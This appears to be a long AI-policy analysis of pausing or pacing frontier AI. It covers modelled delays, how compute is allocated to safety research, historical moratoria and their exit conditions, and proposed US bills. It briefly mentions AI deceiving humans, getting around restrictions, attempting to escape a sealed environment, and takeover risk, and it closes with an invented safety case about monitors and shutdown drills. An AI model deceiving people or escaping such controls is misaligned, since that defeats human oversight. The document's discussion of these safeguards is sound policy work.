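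*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) makes a harsher objection. It compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85. Amodei wants every company to wait 60 to 90 days but will not impose this on Anthropic alone. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Amodei's answer is that competitors matter. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a real sacrifice. Anthropic's investors did not seem to object, since its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved them.

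### How much time each option would gain

Lifland modelled how much Anthropic's two steps and the longer legal wait would delay very capable AI. Gould and Bostock (2026) did the same for waits of 60 and 14 days in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence).

| Measure | Estimate by | Delay | What arrives later | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
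| 15% cap on capabilities R&D | Larsen and Dean | About a year | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself | Cap starts in January 2027; a rough estimate |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days | Superintelligence | Research continues with the best model already in use |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement |
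| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | 3.5 to 5 months | Automation of nearly all office work | Same |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days | Superintelligence | Same as for their 60-day wait |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 2 weeks, then 4 weeks | Full automation of AI research, then of nearly all office work | Company keeps the wait throughout |
| 14-day wait | Häggström | 84 days | Loss of control over AI | Six more generations of models, with no progress at all during the waits |
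| Six-week delay to pretraining | Lifland | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | All other research continues |

The estimates differ partly because they are for different events. Gould and Bostock's 126 days, or about four months, fits Lifland's range for the automation of office work. Lifland's shorter figure is for an earlier milestone, which the company reaches after fewer waits.

Häggström's 84 days is the sum of six 14-day waits, and would be right if all research stopped during each one. But researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so the time lost in each wait depends on how much the new model would have sped up their work.

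We can check this roughly by hand with a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It combines research labour, whether human or AI, with the compute available for experiments:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If each new model doubles the research labour, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. During a 60-day wait, the company uses the old model to do work that would have taken 41 days with the new one, so it loses 19 days. Over Häggström's six generations, that adds up to 114 days. The same calculation for a 14-day wait gives about 27 days. Both results are close to the modelled ones, but this is partly luck, because nobody knows how many generations there will be.

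This also explains how a 60-day wait can cause a delay of 126 days. The company loses only part of each wait, but it has to wait again for every new model. If each model added 20% to the research labour, six 60-day waits would cause a total delay of 34 days. If each multiplied it by ten, the delay would be about 260 days. A waiting period therefore gains the most time if AI starts improving itself very quickly, and causes little delay if it doesn't. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast have less reason to object to a waiting period than to a cap.

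The formula makes the year's delay from the 15% cap look plausible too. Reducing research compute from 64% to 15% of the total would, by itself, slow progress to about 52% of its previous speed, so a year's work would take nearly two years. The real effect might be larger, because AI systems doing research also run on the capped chips.

The pretraining delay gains so little time because it stops only pretraining. Anthropic's staff and models can keep finding better methods during the six weeks, and the run that starts in January will use them. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of this delay, but the true figure would have to be ten times higher to reach even a month. Amodei can still be right that six weeks matters commercially, because a company can lose its place in the market by releasing a model six weeks late, even if the delay has little effect on when dangerous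 AI arrives.

Whether a cap or a wait works better depends largely on what is driving progress now. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and those chips account for some of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right, limits on compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests, and limits on using AI for research would slow it less.

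Lifland's estimates agree with Gould and Bostock's, but this is not independent confirmation, because they all used the AI Futures Project's model. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A shift of years in the forecast doesn't necessarily make an estimate in days useless, because each estimate compares two runs of the same model, one with the wait and one without, and an error in the starting date affects both. The ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers. A strict cap gains the most time, a wait of two or three months gains much less, and a delay to one training run gains almost none.

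Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Of the measures in the table, only the cap would gain that much time. Even Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to establish a longer-lasting policy.

### Should safety research take its chips from customers?

The caps above free up chips for safety work by taking them from capabilities R&D, but a company could also take chips from its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources in an economic model. In the model, a company divides its growing supply of compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, with limits on how much service it can take away from customers and how long it can delay each new capability.

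If a company moves chips from serving customers to safety research, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, but safety researchers have learned more by then. If it takes the chips from capabilities research instead, safety researchers also get more time. The company is then exposed to the risks of each stage for longer, and customers wait longer for better models.

The best source of chips depends on how much customers would gain when the company finishes developing its most advanced models. If they would gain a lot, a delay would deprive them of a lot, so Gan would take the chips from customers. Below a certain level of gain, Gan would also take some from capabilities research.

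In Gan's main calculation, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

This result is awkward for supporters of a cap because it suggests that slowing down adds very little once a company does enough safety research. But the model limits how long the regulator can delay, so it may not show what a long slowdown would do. It also leaves a 51% chance of catastrophe in the worse case, which is too high to accept if there is an alternative. There may also be few chips to take from customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers get 19% of the compute, so halving their share would free less than 10% of the total.

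Gan's result conflicts with the August plan to reserve 70% of compute for customers. Under that minimum, a company could give at most 30% to safety research, even if it stopped all capabilities research. A lower minimum, or none, would allow more.

Gan also finds that, among simple rules with fixed shares, choosing the safety share before anyone knows which safety methods will work is almost as good as choosing it afterward, so Congress could reasonably write a percentage into a statute. The exception is safety work that also makes models more capable, as a good deal of it does.

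### Would a pause end in a sudden jump?

In 2023, some worried about compute overhang, meaning that chips would pile up during a pause and cause a jump in AI capabilities afterwards. The same worry applies to ideas. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, called a pause "bad policy and worse politics" in *Press Play To Continue*. He thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI development and resume later from a worse position. According to a critical reply, *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, part of his argument is that AI development is going fairly well at the moment, because few chips sit idle, several companies compete, and democracies control the chip supply. On this view, a pause would put those advantages at risk.

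Leicht prefers pacing. The options in Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) are limits on inputs such as compute, safety standards that companies must meet before they continue, and limits on how much progress they can make at a time. Leicht would use all three in sequence. Slower progress would give people time to react. At present, security staff may still be dealing with one model's hacking abilities when a freely available copy of it appears, and Congress may need longer to pass a bill than a company needs to produce a new model. Leicht also suggests that pacing might benefit AI companies, because a frightened government would otherwise take blunter measures, such as shutting down one or two labs.

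To estimate the size of the jump, suppose a company trains a new frontier model every three months and doubles its chips every year. Suppose also that better methods cut the compute it needs for the same result about sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates. Its effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, or about 1.9-fold with each new model.

Suppose the government bans large training runs for a year but lets research continue. A company's first model after the ban uses 12 times the effective compute of its last model before the ban. The new model is no better than the one the company would have had by then without the ban, and probably a little worse. But the company has skipped the three models it would have trained in between, so its staff have missed whatever they would have learned from those models' faults.

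If the government also stops research, the supply of chips grows but the methods don't improve. The first step after the pause is then a doubling, about the size of an ordinary step. So the objection is strong against a ban on training runs but fairly weak against a one-year halt to all capabilities R&D. Lifland makes a similar point about "software overhang", the stock of unused methods that builds up when a rule delays only training. He adds that China could steal those methods before they are used. The same concern is one reason annawang's waiting period lets training continue.

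A real halt would stop less progress than this example assumes, because researchers would keep thinking, and people at universities and in other countries would keep publishing. Research would also go faster after the halt than before it, because the company would have twice as many chips for experiments. After a three-year halt it would have eight times as many, and the AI Futures Project warns that so much "dry tinder" could lead to very fast progress as soon as an international agreement broke down. Some American officials might see the spare chips as an advantage, since Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the country's real edge over China is having about nine times as much AI compute.

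Pacing has the same problem if it ends abruptly. A company could return to using 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D on the day a 15% cap expired, more than four times as much as the day before. A halt lifted gradually could produce a smaller jump than a cap that expires overnight, so Leicht's contrast between pausing and pacing is less sharp than it seems.

Town planners face a "race of diligence" when developers rush to get projects under way before a building freeze. AI companies could similarly rush to finish training runs or stockpile data before a pause, although a cut-off date could deal with the training runs.

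The end of a building freeze poses less risk to a town than the end of an AI pause would pose. Property developers can draw up plans during the freeze and file them all on the first morning after it, but by then the new zoning normally applies to them, the permit office processes applications one at a time, and the buildings take months or years to put up. An AI company could restart its research within hours of a pause ending.

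A gradual release would work somewhat like the permit office's queue. If the law raised a 15% cap by ten percentage points every two months, the company in Larsen and Dean's example would need ten months to return to its old level of research, and its research share would never grow by more than two-thirds in one step. Keeping a waiting period during those months would also give people time to test each new model before using it to help build the next.

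## How did earlier pauses with exit conditions end?

Governments have announced temporary halts before and said what would end them. The four described below all lasted much longer than their wording suggested. Officials met the exit condition in only one case, the 2014 pause on certain virus experiments, and doing so took 38 months when they had expected to finish within 12.

| Pause | Trigger | What it stopped | Stated exit | What happened | Length |
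|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants in California | Worries about nuclear waste, and a stricter ballot measure | New nuclear power plants | State finds that a federally approved means of waste disposal exists | No such finding; ban still in force | 50 years so far |
| US virus research | Accidents at federal laboratories | New federal money for experiments that could make three kinds of virus more dangerous | A new federal policy | Officials adopted a review framework in 2017; another pause began in 2025 | 3 years 2 months |
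| Commercial whaling | Shrinking whale stocks and poor data on them | Commercial catches by most member countries | Reassessment by 1990 | Members never agreed to lift it | 40 years so far |
| US internet access taxes | Fear that states would tax a new industry | New state and local taxes on internet access | Expiry after three years | Congress kept renewing it, then made it permanent | 17 years, then permanent |

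These four cases help show how a pause comes to overrun, but they were hand-picked and cannot show how often this happens. They probably overrepresent pauses that overran, since people write less about those that end on schedule or, like the 2010 drilling pause, a few weeks early.

### California's 50-year wait for a waste site

In June 1976, Californians rejected Proposition 15, which would have restricted existing nuclear plants as well as new ones, by about two to one. Days before the vote, the state had passed a milder set of laws.

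Under those laws, nobody can build a new nuclear plant in California until the state's Energy Commission finds that the federal government has approved a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" (as published by LegalFix). The commission must report its finding to the legislature, which can reject it. A similar condition covers reprocessing, which recovers usable material from spent fuel. The legislature exempted four reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre.

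The utility Pacific Gas and Electric sued, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear power in this way. In *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban. Congress had given the federal government sole control over radiation safety, so a state that banned nuclear plants as unsafe would have lost. But states had kept their traditional authority to decide how much electricity they need, what kind of plant should supply it and what customers pay.

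California said its concern was cost. If a plant had nowhere to send spent fuel, its storage could fill up, and its owner might have to shut it down or pay an unknown amount to deal with the waste. The justices accepted this explanation and declined to investigate whether legislators had really been worried about radiation. In 2019 the Court also upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining, and the lead opinion again refused to look into motives. If Congress ever took over AI safety but left other matters to the states, a state might therefore have more success defending a pause on grounds such as electricity bills than on safety grounds.

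The ruling upheld the ban, but it left California waiting for the federal government to act on disposal. Under contracts that followed a 1982 federal law, the government was to start taking spent fuel by 1998, and utilities paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards the cost. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the disposal site, but Nevada fought the plan and the project stalled. The government has since paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for missing the deadline. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026) notes that neither the state's Energy Commission nor the federal nuclear regulator has found that a proven disposal technology exists.

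This case suggests that money and a legal duty are not enough to get the required work done. The federal government had both, and it paid the utilities heavy damages for failing, but Nevada's politicians still had strong reasons to resist.

The ban also discouraged people from studying whether to keep it. According to state assembly member Lisa Calderon, California's energy agencies agreed in 2021 that nuclear power counts as clean energy under the state's climate law, but left it out of their modelling because of the ban. Calderon's 2026 bill, AB 2647, would have ended the ban, but lawmakers had turned it into a study by early May, according to ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026).

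Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026) quotes Calderon as saying that the bill provides the information "to make a new choice". The Energy Commission has until 1 January 2028 to assess whether new nuclear plants could help supply the state at reasonable cost, according to CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026). The ban stays in force in the meantime, and the legislature does not have to act on the assessment.

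Ending the ban might not lead to any new plants. Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate the original agreement to close Diablo Canyon, says in Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) that no California utility has had "the slightest interest" in building more at the current cost. He may be exaggerating slightly, since Southern California Edison supported AB 2647. But if few companies want to build, legislators have little reason to push for a repeal.

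New Jersey dealt with the same problem by changing the condition. Its 1973 law required a disposal plan that met federal standards, a requirement that the governor's office called "an outdated standard that cannot be met". According to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*, a new law lets the state approve a plant that stores its waste safely under federal rules. A company can meet this condition without waiting for the federal government to open a disposal site.

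### The virus research pause that took three times as long as planned

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily. Scientists do it partly to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic. In 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and a dangerous strain of bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom.

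On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government stopped releasing new money for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily between them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). Officials also stopped existing work under contracts, but only asked researchers with existing grants to pause. Privately funded laboratories could carry on.

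The head of a funding agency could exempt a project by finding in writing that it was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover, according to a Q&A the U.S. Government (2014) published that November. NIH later put the number at 21 and let 10 go ahead, five on influenza and five on MERS. Exempting almost half the projects was generous, but the scientists had a good argument for some of the MERS work, because laboratories needed infected animals to test treatments and the natural virus does not make ordinary mice ill.

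The pause had no end date and would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. But the government did publish a schedule, which gave a federal advisory board six months to make recommendations, with public conferences along the way, and officials another three months to write the policy.

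The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) began work that same month, according to its minutes (NSABB, 2014). NIH paid a contractor about $1 million for a detailed study of the risks and benefits. The board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, after 19 months. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department adopted its own framework on 19 December 2017, when NIH lifted the pause. Officials thus took another 19 months after the recommendations, for work that was supposed to take three. A deadline on the study alone would not have limited this second half of the delay.

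Under the 2017 framework, a group of government experts reviewed risky projects before the health department funded them. The group had to find that each project met eight criteria, including that its benefits justified its risks and that no safer method would work as well. The group reviewed only a few projects in the years that followed. Supporters could say this showed how rare such work was, but critics suspected that NIH was sending too few projects for review.

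### The 2025 pause and its missed deadline

The government wrote a broader replacement in 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order that said the previous administration had allowed dangerous research with too little oversight (White House, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, 2025). The order required a new policy within 120 days and a suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research at least until then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Within two days, NIH had stopped accepting applications for such research. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) set out how the agency would suspend or terminate existing projects.

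The 120 days ran out on 2 September 2025 with no new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing the deadline. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July 2026, 321 days late. The order set no penalty for the White House if it was late, but the delay kept researchers' projects on hold.

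Even then the pause continued, because the policy keeps the suspension in force until agencies have published guidance and set up an independent review body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed on 28 July that projects NIH had flagged were still on hold. The policy allows 90 days, until 18 October, for setting up the review body. It allows 120 days for the guidance in one place and 180 in another. If agencies take the full 180 days, the pause will last until at least 16 January 2027, more than 20 months after it began.

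The new policy also ends the pause in two ways. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function work, so the temporary halt has become a lasting ban for those projects. Projects that might meet the definition can go to the review body, which should normally decide within 90 days. The ban still does not cover privately funded work, and according to the policy, stopping that work would require a new law.

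### Why the whale counts did not end the whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission is a group of governments that sets catch limits under a 1946 treaty. For decades it let whalers catch far too many whales, and in the early 1980s its scientists often lacked the data to determine a safe catch. In July 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The change needed three-quarters of the votes cast for or against and got 78%, so two more votes against would have defeated it.

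The members promised a comprehensive assessment "by 1990 at the latest", after which they were obliged only to "consider modification" of the zero limits. They did not say how many whales would be enough, or what would follow if the scientists found that many.

The scientists did their part by surveying whales and developing the Revised Management Procedure, a formula for setting safe catches. It needs only past catches and survey estimates of how many whales are left. It sets the catch limit to zero for any stock below 54% of its estimated original size, and lowers the limit when the estimates are uncertain. The scientists tested it in 100-year simulations of whale populations, including cases where the data were wrong.

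The commission's scientific committee unanimously recommended the formula, but the commission's members declined to adopt it in 1993, and the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The next year the members accepted the formula but decided not to use it until they had also agreed on other rules, including rules for inspectors and observers. Talks on those rules collapsed in 2006.

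By then, Australia, Britain and several other members opposed commercial whaling on principle, so healthy whale populations would not persuade them to allow it. Lifting the moratorium requires the same three-quarters majority as adopting it, which means just over a quarter of the votes can keep it in place. In 2018 Japan proposed a return to limited commercial whaling and lost by 41 votes to 27, winning 40% of the votes when it needed 75%.

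Members could opt out of the whaling moratorium by objecting within 90 days, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure but kept hunting under an exception for scientific research until 2019, when it left the commission and openly resumed commercial whaling. Norway kept its objection and has hunted commercially since 1993.

Many supporters consider the whaling moratorium a great success. The world's whalers killed well over 10,000 whales a year in the early 1980s and now kill fewer than 2,000. A pause that outlasts its stated purpose may still do what many of its backers wanted, but a country that agreed to it as a temporary measure has good reason to feel misled.

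### The internet tax moratorium that kept expiring

In the late 1990s, members of Congress feared that thousands of state and local governments would each tax internet access in their own way and hold back a new industry. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of October 1998 barred these governments from introducing such taxes for three years, though states that already taxed access could continue. It also banned taxes that singled out online sales.

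This moratorium restrained governments rather than companies, and it had a sunset clause instead of an exit condition. Congress ordered a study by a commission of 19 people, including state officials and business executives, who had 18 months to recommend what should come next. A formal recommendation needed a two-thirds majority, or 13 votes. In 2000 a majority wanted to ban access taxes permanently, but they could not get 13 votes. The commission delivered its report on time, with no formal recommendation on the main question.

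The moratorium then expired twice, first for 38 days in 2001. It expired again in November 2003, and 13 months later Congress renewed it and backdated the renewal to cover the gap. In 2007 Congress extended it by seven years. Congress then passed a series of short extensions in spending bills, and in February 2016 it made the moratorium permanent in a trade law. States that had been allowed to keep their old taxes had to drop them by mid-2020. Together they lost several hundred million dollars a year, without compensation from Congress.

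Few members of Congress wanted voters to blame them for a tax on internet bills, and leaders could attach a renewal to a bill that had to pass anyway. These factors outweighed the advantage the sunset clause gave the states, which could win by waiting for the pause to expire.

The gaps did little harm because a state needs time to pass and collect a new tax, and Congress could cancel the tax afterwards. Gaps in an AI pause would be much more serious, because 38 days might be long enough to finish a training run. Congress could backdate the renewal, but a company that had finished a run would still know what it had learned.

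### Who could keep each pause going

| Pause | Who could block its end | If nobody acted | Who had to do the work | Could the restricted party meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Federal officials, Nevada in practice, and California's legislature | Continued | Federal government, with funding and a deadline | No |
| Virus research, 2014 | White House and health officials | Continued | Advisory board and paid contractor, then officials | No, but researchers could seek exemptions |
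| Virus research, 2025 | White House and funding agencies | Continued | White House, then agencies, with no penalty for delay | No |
| Whaling | Just over a quarter of the votes | Continued | Scientific committee | No, but countries could opt out or leave |
| Internet taxes | A majority in Congress, normally with the president | Lapsed | Unpaid commission that needed two-thirds to agree | There was no condition to meet |

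Whether a pause continued or lapsed by default mattered less than one might expect. Three of the original four continued by default and one lapsed by default, but all four outlasted their first timetable. The default only determines which side needs enough votes to change the outcome. Supporters of the internet tax moratorium repeatedly needed votes to extend it, and they always got them eventually. In California, opponents of the nuclear ban needed votes to end it, and in 2026 they had to settle for a study. If the 1976 law had needed renewal every few years, the ban might well have ended during a period when nuclear power was more popular.

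Defaults probably matter most when neither side has a reliable majority, which could easily be the case in a Congress considering an AI pause. They would also matter more if renewal were difficult. The whaling moratorium passed with 78% of the vote in 1982. If renewing it had required a three-quarters majority every five years, a few countries changing sides could have ended it.

Three of the four pauses produced a finished study. The whaling scientists produced their formula, the virus board made its recommendations and the internet tax commission sent in its report. Only the federal search for a nuclear waste site did not finish its work. Whether a study had funding mattered less than whether anyone had to act on it. The whaling commission could ignore its scientists indefinitely, and the health department could take 19 months over a three-month job.

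The 2014 virus pause did end, probably helped by two differences from the others. The government could meet the exit condition itself, since officials only had to adopt a policy, and nobody outside the executive branch could veto that policy. However, any policy would have satisfied the condition, whether good or bad. Two administrations later, the government decided that the oversight was too weak and began a new pause.

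The people whose work had stopped could not meet any of these exit conditions on their own. Utilities paid for a waste site, but only the federal government could open one. Whalers could help count whales but could not change Australia's view of whaling. When people cannot end a pause by improving their own conduct, they have more reason to fight it, evade it, or withdraw from the agreement, as Japan did.

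Some conditions for ending an AI pause would also be largely outside a company's control. The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety resembles the whaling moratorium, because a company could make its own models much safer and still be unable to produce a consensus. A condition that depended on a treaty would leave a company waiting for foreign governments, much as California has waited for the federal government. A company would have far more control over a condition such as showing outside testers that its model cannot break out of a sealed test environment.

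Matthew Barnett's objection that temporary halts tend to outlive their purpose fits the nuclear and whaling cases fairly well. It also fits the American nuclear test moratorium of 1992, which lasted far longer than its original nine months. It fits the 2014 virus pause less well, since that one ran late but ended when its condition was met. In the whaling case, the members disagreed about the purpose. Some wanted time to count whales and others wanted to end whaling, and the promise to "consider modification" was vague enough for both groups to vote for it. A vague exit condition can also win votes for an AI pause, both from people who want a few months of safety research and from people who never want the work to resume. The two groups would then only be postponing their argument about whether to end the pause until the research was finished and the companies asked to restart.

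## What should end an AI pause, and who should decide?

A vague exit condition can help a pause become law, but it leaves someone to decide later whether development should restart. Bills and proposals for an AI pause use six kinds of exit condition. One is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

| Exit | Can anyone meet it? | Can anyone measure it? | How could people game it? | Who could block it? |
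|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Yes, by waiting | Yes | Stall the study until the date arrives | Nobody, unless lawmakers extend the pause |
| New legislation | Only Congress and the president | Yes | Pass a weak law that ends the pause | A Senate minority or the president |
| Working regulator | The government | Partly, by counting staff and rules | Publish thin rules, or leave posts empty | The president, the Senate or a judge |
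| Accepted safety case | Each company, in principle | Only as well as the tests allow | Train the model to pass, or pick a friendly auditor | The auditor or regulator |
| Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody alone | Roughly, with surveys | Choose who answers and how to word the question | Any large group of doubters |
| Vote of a commission | Its members | Yes | Appoint sympathetic members | A minority of members, or a president who leaves seats empty |

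A fixed date is the easiest way to end a pause to check, and the hardest to block. But it lets a careless company restart on the same day as a careful one, so neither gains anything by making its models safer during the pause. Another option is to let each company restart once it has made a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that its model is safe enough. A company can meet this condition through its own work, but this option also depends the most on tests that nobody has built yet.

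### A moratorium that waits for a law

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to data center construction "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts for a single rack of computers, even if those computers don't run AI. The bill would stop both new construction and work on half-finished data centers, which Lordstown's ban had exempted.

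The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them.
- Workers share the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses.
- New data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, get no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the consent of the communities they affect.

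One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. This is sensible drafting, because no statute can ensure that a data center never harms the environment, and without the express clause a developer could ask a judge to rule that Congress had done enough.

The list of aims has little legal force, though. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium in one sentence and do nothing for workers. In practice, the moratorium continues until Congress ends it by an ordinary vote. The list matters politically because it gives many groups a reason to oppose repeal until their own aims are met. A senator who cared only about AI safety could get an excellent safety law in the first year and still see the moratorium continue because of a dispute over union labour. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, even describes the list as "not limited to" these aims.

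The bill has no sunset clause, fines or prison terms. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on 11 subjects, including noise, water use and wages, and could use subpoenas and inspections to check them. None of the 11 covers which models a data center trains or how dangerous they are. This is a large gap if the bill is partly meant to protect "the future of humanity", as its text says, because nobody would be required to do the safety work while construction stopped.

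### A pause that waits for a regulator

Sanders's second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, targets AI development itself. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes the co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, complaining that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause other advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

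The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the version of 23 September covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The change narrows the ban, since a model that only equals people at many office tasks no longer counts. Both versions also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

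The temporary pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. The sponsors' summary gives no date by which the pause would end if the department never met those conditions.

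"Fully staffed" is a poor exit condition if officials read it literally, because large agencies almost always have vacancies. Even a looser version could take years to meet. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later, but senators who wanted to weaken it blocked a permanent director until July 2013. Senators who liked the AI pause could prolong it by blocking a nominee, and a president could prolong it by not nominating anyone. Companies would then wait for an appointment that had nothing to do with how safe their models were.

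A judge could strike down the department's rules after the department has published them and the pause has ended. The statute should specify whether the pause would then resume.

#### The precursor traits

A separate part of the bill may matter more than the pause. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. They include the ability to:

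- Automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development.
- Get around restrictions to hack into computers.
- Help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- Deceive humans.
- Modify its own functions.

The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits. Reason points out that the sponsors said today's models can hack into computers and automate research, so by their own description the bill would outlaw models already in use.

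This makes the exit from the pause largely useless. If the ban on precursor traits is permanent, like the ban on superintelligence, a company could wait for the department to open, apply for a charter, and still be unable to train a competitive model. The sponsors expect the department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which could solve the problem if developers knew how to remove them reliably. A ban on possession also goes well beyond a pause, because a company that stopped all research could still break the law by keeping an existing model.

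Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations. A court might well find the law too vague, because an engineer would have trouble knowing in advance whether a training run will produce something that "could lead to" superintelligence.

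In September, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass, although employees at several AI companies endorsed it. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. It would be easier to pass and understand, but Casar said it would last until "we have better control on the situation", which is even vaguer than waiting for a department.

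### Scientific consensus and public support

The 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a prohibition on building it that would last at least until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be done "safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, were among the signers. The U.S. Senate bill on data centers quotes the statement in its findings.

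Wide agreement is reasonable to require for something that might kill everyone. The requirement is also less restrictive than it would be for AI in general, because the statement covers only superintelligence and companies could keep improving ordinary models. But a law would need a way to tell when scientists agree.

Suppose Congress required 80% of 1,000 AI researchers to agree in a survey before the prohibition could end, and 300 of them worked for the companies that wanted to restart. If all 300 agreed, along with 72% of the other 700, the total would be 804, which is enough to meet the requirement. If the survey left out company staff, only 72% would agree, and the prohibition would stay. Company staff know the most about the newest models but also have jobs and shares at stake, so there are good arguments both for counting them and for leaving them out.

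Public support raises similar problems. Voters would probably answer differently if asked about allowing research "under strict safety rules" than if asked about "machines smarter than people". A law could require several polls over a year, with wording fixed in advance, which would at least prevent a brief swing in opinion from deciding whether the pause ends.

The two conditions are also only a minimum. The signers said what must happen before the prohibition ends, but not whether anyone must then end it, a flaw the whaling moratorium shared.

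### How a safety case could end a pause

Britain made offshore oil companies write safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. To end an AI pause with a safety case, a company would write one for a single model or training run, outside auditors would try to refute it, and a regulator would accept or reject it. Other companies would stay paused until the regulator accepted their own cases.

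As an invented example, a company wants to resume work on an AI agent that writes software. Its main claim is that the agent cannot reach the internet without permission. It offers three pieces of evidence:

1. Outside testers attacked the sealed environment for a month, and the company closed every gap they found.
2. Monitoring software caught 98% of the escape attempts that testers staged.
3. In drills, staff shut down every copy of the agent within minutes.

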